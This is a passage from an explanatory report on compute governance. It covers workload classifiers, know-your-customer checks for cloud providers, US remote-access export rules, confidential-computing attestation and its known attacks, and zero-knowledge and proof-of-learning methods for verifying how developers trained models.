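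Ansari reports that classifiers trained on collections such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a research computer at MIT, identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. This is promising for cooperative customers, but researchers on a university machine have no reason to disguise their jobs, and those jobs are far smaller than frontier training runs. Accuracy might be higher or lower on a commercial cloud.

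Ansari found no systematic tests of classifiers against customers who try to evade them, which is an important gap. A developer could disguise a training run by pausing it at irregular intervals, sending meaningless traffic or mixing in other work. Each method wastes chip time that the developer has paid for, but without tests we don't know whether fooling a classifier would add 1 percent to the cost of a training run or double it.

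A classifier that is 95 percent accurate can also produce mostly false alarms when the jobs of interest are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job. It flags 95 of the large runs, but it also flags 5 percent of the other 99,900 jobs, or 4,995. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged jobs are large training runs.

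A second check would remove most of the false alarms. If it were also 95 percent accurate, and its errors were independent of the first check's, both checks would flag about 340 jobs, of which about 90 would be large runs. Checking the size of each job first would work better. Even at peak speed, an H100 would need 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the provider can use its billing records to rule out every job that used fewer hours. The cut-off would have to be lower for customers who train in a faster, less precise format. If 400 jobs remained, including all 100 large runs, the classifier would catch 95 of the large runs and raise 15 false alarms.

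The provider could then ask those 110 customers what they used the chips for, as a bank might ask about a suspicious transfer. Some might say they trained several small models rather than one large one. Total chip-hours can't distinguish the two cases, so Heim and colleagues suggest that customers give evidence of what they ran, which the provider would check against its own records. The provider should also add up all of a customer's jobs before applying the cut-off, because a developer could otherwise stay below it by stopping and restarting its training.

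### Knowing the customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute would require cloud providers to establish who their customers are, as banks must before opening an account. In a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, the provider would record a large customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. It would also keep a running count of the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold.

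Avellar and Grunewald describe a thorough customer check for chip exporters, which a cloud provider could also use. The provider would collect the customer's registration, shareholders, directors and intended use, then compare the names with government lists of restricted companies. Commercial software can search corporate filings for hidden links to those companies, though it will miss any that are absent from its database. An independent auditor could later confirm that the provider had made the checks and had not avoided awkward answers, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage questions about the customer's plans.

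They rate both the checks and the audits "medium" for effectiveness, meaning a sophisticated company could evade them. Comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business rates only "low". The comparison would flag a small biology laboratory that rented thousands of chips, but a front company can choose a line of business that explains its computing.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC requirements costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective at reducing the abuse of cloud services at scale. It was responding to a broad proposal that was also meant to stop hackers from renting American servers. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only a few very large customers, because a background check costs very little compared with a bill of tens of millions of dollars.

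### What customers can keep private

A provider can make all of these checks without reading a customer's code, data or model, but other questions depend on that content. For example, US Executive Order 14110 set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a provider cannot tell from power use whether a model is learning from DNA or from English text. A provider also cannot tell from outside whether a developer carried out a particular safety test. Confidential computing, which shields code and data from the provider while the chips process them, would hide such details more thoroughly, but the provider would still know how many chip-hours, how much power and how much traffic the work used. Heim and colleagues hope that with more research the same technology will let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

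Information about customers can be sensitive even when it doesn't describe their models. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what cloud companies may disclose. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, argued that the act protects a customer's name, address, telephone number and means of payment, and that the government can get them from a provider only through legal process. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, said the act would cover most of the companies subject to the proposed reporting rule. If they are right, the Commerce Department could not solve the problem by itself, and Congress would have to change the law.

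Monitoring could also expand. *Compute Monitoring*, an article published by Harvard's law and technology journal, warns that governments could require providers to open and hand over more than usage records to learn what the compute was for. Heim and colleagues would leave detailed records with the provider and give regulators only summary figures unless an investigation or court case required more. Fewer people would see the records, but providers would still have to collect them.

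### Several providers, or none

A customer can avoid one provider's limit by using several providers. If the limit is 2.8 million chip-hours, a developer that needs 3 million can buy 1 million from each of three companies. Spreading a single training run over distant sites has technical drawbacks, though these are shrinking. A customer with many separate jobs can divide them among providers with almost no difficulty.

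The usual reply is that providers could share their reports. Avellar and Grunewald compare this to how American financial institutions exchange information about suspected fraud. Three providers that pooled their figures would see that the developer had used 3 million chip-hours. But they would have to recognise it as the same customer, and a developer using three shell companies would look like three unrelated customers. Sharing therefore depends on good ownership checks. It also depends on foreign providers taking part, since customers could otherwise move to a country with weaker rules.

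A developer with its own data centre has no outside provider to report on it. This is a serious gap, because several leading AI companies run their own data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would treat any company that supplies its own computing as a provider with the same duties. That would close the legal gap, but the company would be reporting on itself. An outsider could at least use infrared images to find an undeclared data centre by its heat.

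### The law on rented chips

The United States first tried to regulate cloud providers through executive orders. In January 2021, Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring providers to identify their foreign customers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the department had issued no rule by October 2023, when Order 14110 expanded the request. Providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers checked identities, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed detailed rules in early 2024, to which SIIA, CDT and the Chamber objected. Order 14110 was revoked a year later. Ansari sees the order as evidence that governments can run such a reporting system, but he accepts that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if providers or customers tried to deceive.

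Congress has tried to extend export law to rented chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In mid-November it had still not passed the Senate, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

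The Commerce Department has already restricted remote access, in the same rule that introduced licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

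The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it, and so would five of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. INF Tech reportedly rented 32 such racks, almost seven times the limit. A data centre that stayed just below the limit could still provide 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year, assuming that each H100 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

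The rule makes know-your-customer (KYC) checks a condition of buying chips. Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. The limit covers the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also applies to chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

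The rule has two notable gaps. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. It also exempts data centres that provide the restricted companies with computing only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption applies only if the system does nothing else and generates no new content. Confirming this requires knowing what the chips are doing, but a provider's billing records will not show whether a customer is also training a language model.

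The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The department now claims that its October 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. NVIDIA has adopted a similar limit and will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. For a large operator, this limit is much looser than the new rule's. A company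 with 20,000 H100s could rent 10,000 of them to Chinese companies under NVIDIA's policy, but the new rule requires a licence at 758.

Suppliers still depend on what data centre operators tell them. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of provisioned compute, in which a provider would report each large customer's total compute use twice a year, supported by allocation logs and billing records. The totals for all customers should match the chip-hours the provider billed. An auditor could also compare them with the site's electricity use. If a provider declared 700 H100s but was running 7,000, it would have to explain about 8 extra megawatts. Electricity use would not expose a provider that declared all 7,000 but listed a Chinese customer's share under another name, so the auditor would also have to trace who had paid to use the chips.

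## Can a chip prove what software it is running?

A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours without knowing which program used them. Some of that information can come from **attestation**, in which a chip signs a report identifying itself and the software it started with. Chips that can do this usually also have a **trusted execution environment**, a protected part of the processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. Manufacturers sell the two together as confidential computing. A typical customer is a hospital that wants to process patient records on a rented server without the cloud provider reading them.

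### From a fused key to a signed report

An AI server has GPUs for the heavy arithmetic and ordinary processors (CPUs) that run the operating system. Each kind of processor signs its own report. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how this works on NVIDIA's GPUs:

1. NVIDIA fuses a private key into the GPU at the factory and certifies the matching public key.
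2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and loads only firmware that passes. The hardware then blocks changes until the next reset.
3. The GPU measures what it has loaded, which means hashing its firmware and settings. It also creates a new key pair for signing reports, and signs the public half with the fused key.
4. The verifier sends a random challenge. The GPU signs the challenge together with the measurements and returns them.
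5. The verifier follows the certificates from the signing key to the fused key, and from there to NVIDIA. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier compares each measurement with the value NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware. A single mismatch fails the check.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, but not the program that trains the model. That program starts on the CPU, so the CPU's report matters more for governance. NVIDIA's system works with two CPU technologies, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both put the customer's whole operating system in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. The CPU hashes the virtual machine's software before the virtual machine starts. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design for running large clusters this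 way, in which the hash covers everything from the firmware to the application. Once both reports pass, the developer can safely send in the key that decrypts the model's weights.

### What the report leaves open

A valid report identifies the software but does not show whether it is being used for a permitted task. If the hashes match a standard version of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the verifier knows that nobody has altered the library. But the same library can train a spam filter or a frontier model. A report is more informative if the software can do only one thing and the verifier has read its code. Every update changes the hash, so someone has to review each new version.

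The measurement is also taken at start-up, and an attacker can still exploit a bug in the approved software afterwards. Schambach and colleagues point out that ordinary administrative access is also a weakness. Many companies manage their clusters with Kubernetes, whose administrator can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. An administrator could use this access to read a hospital's records. A developer subject to regulation could start an approved job, obtain a valid report and then use the same access to run something else. Schambach and colleagues' system reduces the risk by measuring the application separately and releasing keys only to that application.

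Confidential computing can also interfere with other checks. In this mode, NVIDIA disables a GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a job is doing, and lets the operator see only basic data on the card's health. A cloud provider that wanted to classify workloads would have to rely on power use and network traffic.

### Proving a property without showing the work

**Property attestation** could show a regulator that a developer had run a particular safety test, without giving anyone the model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for large language models, built using Intel's TDX and one NVIDIA H100.

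Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model scored 90 percent on a safety test. The developer runs the test in a confidential virtual machine, using a measuring program that the regulator has reviewed. The program hashes the model and the test questions as it loads them, runs the test, and hashes the score. The CPU signs a report that contains these hashes, a challenge and the hash of the virtual machine's software. The regulator has the questions and the claimed score, so it can recompute their hashes and compare them with those in the report, but it sees only a hash of the model. If the developer later produces reports on the model's responses to users, a matching model hash shows that users are getting the model that took the test.

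The same method can cover training, fine-tuning and data preparation, and developers can add new properties by writing new measuring programs. One such program could calculate the training compute and report only whether it was below the EU's threshold, which would expose a developer that had under-reported its tokens. Chantasantitam and colleagues did not build this program, and it would not cover training runs the developer carried out elsewhere.

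Training data causes a difficulty because it is often too large for protected memory. The program has to read records from an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change them after the program had hashed the whole file. It therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Training usually takes records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. The solution is a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the individual records:

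H = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*d*ₙ, *n*), modulo a large prime

Here *d*ᵢ is the record at position *i* in the dataset. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so every shuffle gives the same H. Each hash also includes the record's position, so H changes if the owner supplies record 7 when the program requested record 3.

Hashing a record this way takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the task, so it adds proportionally less time to tasks that involve more other work. The increases in the table are relative to the same task on the same confidential machine without the measurements. For tasks that use a dataset, the data stays on disk.

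| Task | Without measurement | With measurement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Fifty prompts to Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| A single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |
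| Preparing a small text dataset | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11 percent for common operations. The figure is that low partly because they divide the added time by the total time, which includes the addition. A single prompt has a high overhead because the program must first hash the whole model, which takes about 27 seconds. A company serving many users could spread that time over thousands of responses.

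These overheads look acceptable, but the experiments are far smaller than frontier training. They used one GPU to train GPT-2, which has less than a three-thousandth of the parameters of a 400-billion-parameter model. For training across many machines, each machine could hash its share of the data and a verifier could combine the results, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the problem of corrupted machines to later work. They also checked their protocol with software that searches for logical flaws, which found none on the assumption that nobody physically attacks the hardware.

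### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and extended it in the Blackwell generation.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Firewalls around a protected region | Protected, reportedly with encryption |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted in software | Encrypted in software, or in hardware with a compatible CPU |
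| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one protected environment | One, or eight with open links between them | Up to eight |

Published accounts are unclear about whether GPU memory is encrypted. ACM Queue describes Hopper's protection as firewalls that block access from the CPU and other GPUs, so the GPU can work on its data at full speed. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt GPU memory, but don't explain how the two generations differ. Firewalls stop a cloud operator's software, but they might not stop someone who can open the machine and probe its parts.

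The change in the links between GPUs matters more for AI, because large models run on several GPUs that constantly exchange data. On Hopper, anyone who could tap those links could read the data. Blackwell encrypts the links, but the encryption did not work at first. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not get it working on eight GPUs until NVIDIA released a later driver. Older claims that confidential computing cannot securely span several GPUs are therefore out of date, at least for eight GPUs in one machine.

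### What it costs to run

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200s, with confidential computing on and off. NVIDIA published its own figures for the newer B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Schambach and colleagues took measurements on Hopper, as did Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

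| Chip | Job | Cost of confidential computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Inference | 4–8% less output | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H200 | Inference | 35–63% less output | Schambach and colleagues |
| B200 | Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% less output for typical requests, 14% for short responses | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Inference | 1–7.5% less output | NVIDIA |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | Each step takes 11–13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
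| B200 | Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | Each step takes 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

Much of the variation in the inference figures probably comes from software. Under confidential computing, the GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but each CPU instruction to start a piece of work travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test program that sent 181 of these instructions per step, confidential computing made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the instructions into one, confidential computing made the step only 4 percent longer. Standard serving software on a single B200 produced 34 to 39 percent less output under confidential computing. With patched software and another model, the median loss across ten combinations of prompt and response length was 1.2 percent, and the worst was 6.5 percent.

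The slowdown in training comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, so better software cannot remove it. A 65-day training run with the same proportional slowdown would take seven or eight days longer. That would be a substantial but not prohibitive expense for a frontier developer.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which builds a confidential computing platform, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so independent tests would be useful. The larger uncertainty is how much confidential mode slows communication between servers, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs consists of 2,000 servers of this size. In confidential mode, their GPUs cannot send data directly over the network, so each transfer has to pass through the CPUs and a slow encrypted channel. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts the links across a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat.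 This would reduce the problem, but a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would still need more than 220 racks.

### When the owner is the suspect

Commercial confidential computing protects a customer from the cloud operator's software and staff, but not from whoever has physical control of the machine. Asad and colleagues acknowledge this. A cloud company usually owns the hardware and runs the software on it, and their design trusts the company not to tamper with the hardware but does not trust it as the software operator.

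This arrangement suits a hospital, because a large cloud company would risk its business by attacking its own servers to read patient records. In compute governance, by contrast, the party under suspicion is often a developer that owns the data centre, employs the staff and has years to work on the machines in private. It already owns the data, and would attack the machines to obtain a signing key so that it could produce false reports.

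In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that still had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. With those keys, they ran GPU work outside the protected environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. The attack also compromised AMD's confidential virtual machines. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

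Two similar attacks, WireTap by the same team and Battering RAM by another group, had appeared shortly before. Both compromised Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs. The title of the Battering RAM paper calls the attack "low-cost". According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks were specific to an earlier generation of its server processors. The TEE.fail attack is more serious because it works on current hardware.

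AMD said it had no plans for a fix because physical attacks were outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and Intel took the same view of its own technology (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive. There was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

The exclusions leave a gap in NVIDIA's design. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including attacks on the server's main memory, and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. But that memory belongs to the CPU, whose makers exclude all physical attacks. The GPU's attestation also depends on the CPU.

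*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker can use software alone, without physical access, to recover the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. AMD had tied these keys to firmware versions so that a verifier could tell whether a processor was up to date, but someone who has the secret can make outdated firmware look current. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP.

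These results mean that a signed report from today's hardware is weak evidence if the owner is determined to cheat. With a stolen key, a developer could sign the hash of a dataset it never used or a test score its model never achieved. An attack costs under $1,000, which would not deter a developer when the servers themselves can be worth roughly $540,000 each, as in Taiwan's smuggling case of August 2026. Ansari associates physical attacks mainly with well-funded criminal groups and states, but at that price an ordinary company could attempt one too.

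The number of machines involved offers some protection. If a regulator kept a register of every processor and required each to sign its reports with its own key, a developer would have to extract a key from every machine whose work it wanted to misreport. Doing this on 2,000 servers would involve many employees, any of whom might disclose it, and inspectors might notice signs of tampering. This may be enough for a domestic regulator that can fine companies and protect whistleblowers. A treaty partner has much less reason to rely on it, because a state can order its staff to keep quiet.

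### Trusting the manufacturer

Even if nobody steals a key, the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) compares Intel's and AMD's CPU systems. Checking a report from Intel's TDX involves contacting Intel's online service. AMD's processors sign their reports locally with keys unique to each device, which avoids this contact, but the certificates still lead back to AMD. NVIDIA publishes the reference measurements for its firmware and decides which certificates to revoke.

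A manufacturer could certify a key that was never inside a genuine chip, or sign firmware that gives false measurements. It could also make genuine chips fail verification by revoking their certificates. An American regulator might accept this risk, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies with a lot to lose. China would have to rely on those companies to certify American compliance, and might reasonably fear that the US government could pressure them.

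The proposed fixes each address part of the problem:

- Verifiers could keep their own copies of certificates and reference measurements. The manufacturer could not then cut them off, although they would still rely on its original signatures.
- Chip makers could use an open design for the part that holds the keys. Ansari mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, which researchers have recommended for a future governance processor. Outside experts could examine the design, but they would also need to confirm that the factory had built it faithfully.
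- A report could include evidence of where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes such assurance about the data centre behind a confidential virtual machine. This would help a customer who trusts a particular cloud company, but not a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner.
- Tamper-evident casings could reveal physical attacks, provided inspectors can visit. They would not expose a flaw that the manufacturer had hidden in the chip.

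Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it requires much more computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing, according to Chrapek and colleagues. It also doesn't show that the computer did the right calculation. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this, but they too require a lot of computation for large models.

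## Can a developer prove how a model was trained or run?

Attestation adds little overhead to a job, but a developer who extracts a chip's key can sign false reports. Other methods check the computation itself. A developer can prove mathematically that it did the work correctly, keep training records so that a verifier can replay parts of the training, or let a verifier regenerate a sample of the model's answers.

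### How a zero-knowledge proof covers a neural network

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks: commitment, sumcheck and lookup.

The developer first makes a **commitment** to the model's weights and to the values that each layer passes to the next. These proofs use a kind of commitment that lets the developer answer a question about the committed numbers, and prove the answer, while keeping the rest secret. With the simple commitment described earlier, the developer later had to hand over the whole file.

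**Sumcheck** deals with multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Each number in the result is a long sum of products. Sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 2, 5, 1 and 7 and claims that they add up to 15:

1. The developer writes the numbers as a formula, f(*x*, *y*) = 2 − *x* + 3*y* + 3*xy*, which gives 2, 5, 1 and 7 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.
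2. It adds f(*x*, 0) and f(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 7 + *x*. The verifier tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 7 + 8 = 15, as claimed.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 3. The sum should now be 10.
4. The developer sends f(3, *y*) = −1 + 12*y*. The verifier tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and gets −1 + 11 = 10, as expected.
5. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 5, which gives 59. The developer uses its commitment to prove that f(3, 5) really is 59.

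A developer that claimed a total of 16 would have to send a false formula in step 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random *x*. The developer would then have to keep lying until step 5, when the commitment would expose the lie. Real proofs use *x* and *y* drawn from an enormous range, so a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. They also mask the messages with random numbers so that the verifier learns nothing from them.

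**Lookup** handles functions that are awkward to build from addition and multiplication, such as exponentials. The developer and the verifier agree on a table of every valid input and its output, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table. A function with 16-bit inputs needs a table with 65,536 rows.

### Why proving costs so much more than computing

Checking a proof usually takes between a few milliseconds and several seconds. Producing one takes far longer, partly because AI chips are built for different arithmetic. They are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and they round the results. Proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often about 256 bits long, so a chip has to break each multiplication into many smaller ones. Most proof software leaves the fastest parts of the chip idle.

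A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. An ordinary training run can discard most of these values quickly, but the prover has to keep or recreate them, commit to them and answer questions about them. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

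The commitments are also slow to compute. With one common method, committing to about 1.1 gigabytes of data and proving a fact about it took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. For comparison, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes in 16-bit format.

### What current systems can prove

Most published systems prove inference. zkLLM proves one pass of a model over a prompt, and DeepProve can prove a whole generated answer. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The company Attestable reports much faster results for inference on its blog, but they have not been peer-reviewed. The last system in the table, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proves how well a finished model scores on a test.

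| System | What it proves | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 803 s |
| DeepProve | A generated answer | 270 million | Server CPU | About 0.7 s per token |
| Attestable (unreviewed company claim) | Inference | 31 billion | One H100 GPU | About 0.02 s per token |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 122–249 s |
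| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 131 s |

The figures come from different tasks and chips, so they give only a rough comparison. zkLLM also needs 986 seconds to commit to the weights, but it can reuse that commitment for later proofs. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and proving each pass separately for a 2,000-token answer would take zkLLM about 18 days. DeepProve avoids this by proving the whole answer at once, though only for small models so far. If Attestable's claim is right, it needs about a twentieth of zkLLM's time per token for a model more than twice as large.

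VeriLoRA's developers report that proving a fine-tuning step takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. Xia and colleagues ran the software on a 7-billion-parameter model and got much higher ratios, from 5,000 with 64 tokens to 11,100 with 2,048. The 11,100 figure looks wrong. The proof took 253 seconds, which implies that the plain step took 0.023 seconds. But processing 2,048 tokens takes at least 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP before any learning starts, and an A100 running at peak speed needs 0.09 seconds for that. The developers' estimate of a thousand is therefore the safer figure.

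At that ratio, the 65-day training run from the first section would take about 178 years to prove on the same machines. Different machines can prove different steps at the same time, but finishing the proof in 65 days would take 16 million chips instead of 16,000. The ratio may be even higher for training from scratch, because VeriLoRA commits to the original weights once and reuses the commitment, while full training changes every weight at every step.

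Proofs of full training exist only for much smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves that a committed model was trained on a committed dataset. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

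*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which calculation it is checking. A leading developer's training procedure is often a trade secret too.

A valid proof can also mislead. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof still passes, though the provider did only a fraction of the work. A regulator therefore can't treat a proof of inference as evidence of how much compute a company used. Software mistakes are another risk. In one version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could alter the weights and the proof would still pass, because the code never tied the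 weights' values to the claim.

### Proving a finished model's score

zkLLMPoT avoids most of the cost by ignoring how the developer trained the model. The auditor decides what to measure, and the developer commits to the finished weights. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer runs the model on the questions and proves its score. The cost depends on the size of the model and the length of the test, and is the same whether training took a day or a year.

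This could support the safety test described in the previous section without requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. It would show that the committed model scored 90 percent on the regulator's questions, but not whether training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP or included forbidden data. It also uses a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number form, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

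Committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on one A100, so a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours. Scoring a 13-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions of 512 tokens each would take about 36 hours at the published speed. Liang and colleagues estimated that speed by timing the parts of the proof separately on made-up numbers and adding the results, rather than by timing a complete proof about a real model.

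### Replaying a training run

Developers already save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can restart after a fault. In 2021 Jia and co-authors proposed **proof-of-learning**, which uses these checkpoints as evidence of how the model was trained. The developer keeps the checkpoints and records the order of the training data and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier picks one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow it, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint.

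Suppose a run has a million steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every thousand. Replaying ten of the intervals between checkpoints would take 1 percent of the original compute, or about 16 hours on the same machines. But a developer could record the start and end of training honestly and hide all the undeclared work in one falsified interval between them. A random sample of ten intervals would have only a 1 percent chance of including it.

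Jia and co-authors therefore had the verifier check the intervals in which the weights changed most. They argued that forging a full record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less. In 2022 Zhang and co-authors made tiny changes to the training data, chosen so that a replay would lead from one invented checkpoint to the next. In 2023 Fang and co-authors showed that a forger can exploit the verifier's rules by including a few large, genuine updates for the verifier to pick, or by making each false step small enough to fall within the margin allowed for rounding errors.

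Shavit's 2023 proposal built an inspection system around such records. Each chip would occasionally store a hash of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a **training transcript** that explained each one. The verifier would replay parts of the transcript on trusted machines. Because the hashes would come from the chips, the developer could not simply invent a training history afterwards unless it had tampered with the chips.

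Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed **proof-of-training-data**, a scheme that makes the records harder to forge. The developer commits to its dataset and its random choices in advance, so it cannot pick a convenient order for the data later. The verifier also tests what each checkpoint has memorised. A model usually predicts text better just after training on it. If a checkpoint predicts the batch listed as most recent in the transcript no better than data not yet used, the transcript is probably false. The tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning then known. A small amount of undeclared data would still be hard to notice, because it would barely change the results.

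More recent work has tried to remove the margin allowed for rounding errors, so that a forger can't hide small false steps in it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made different kinds of GPU produce exactly the same training results by calculating more precisely than necessary, rounding often, and recording how to round borderline cases. They showed this for models of up to about 100 million parameters.

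Researchers are also learning how much time and storage it takes to keep detailed evidence. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the values passing between parts of the model, then reruns a random sample of the computation inside trusted hardware. The system added 11 to 36 percent to training time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

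### Combining records with proofs

Replaying a run normally gives the verifier the developer's weights, data and code. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to keep them private:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that fix its dataset, starting weights and training procedure.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate values at every step. A separate device fingerprints the data that passes between servers.
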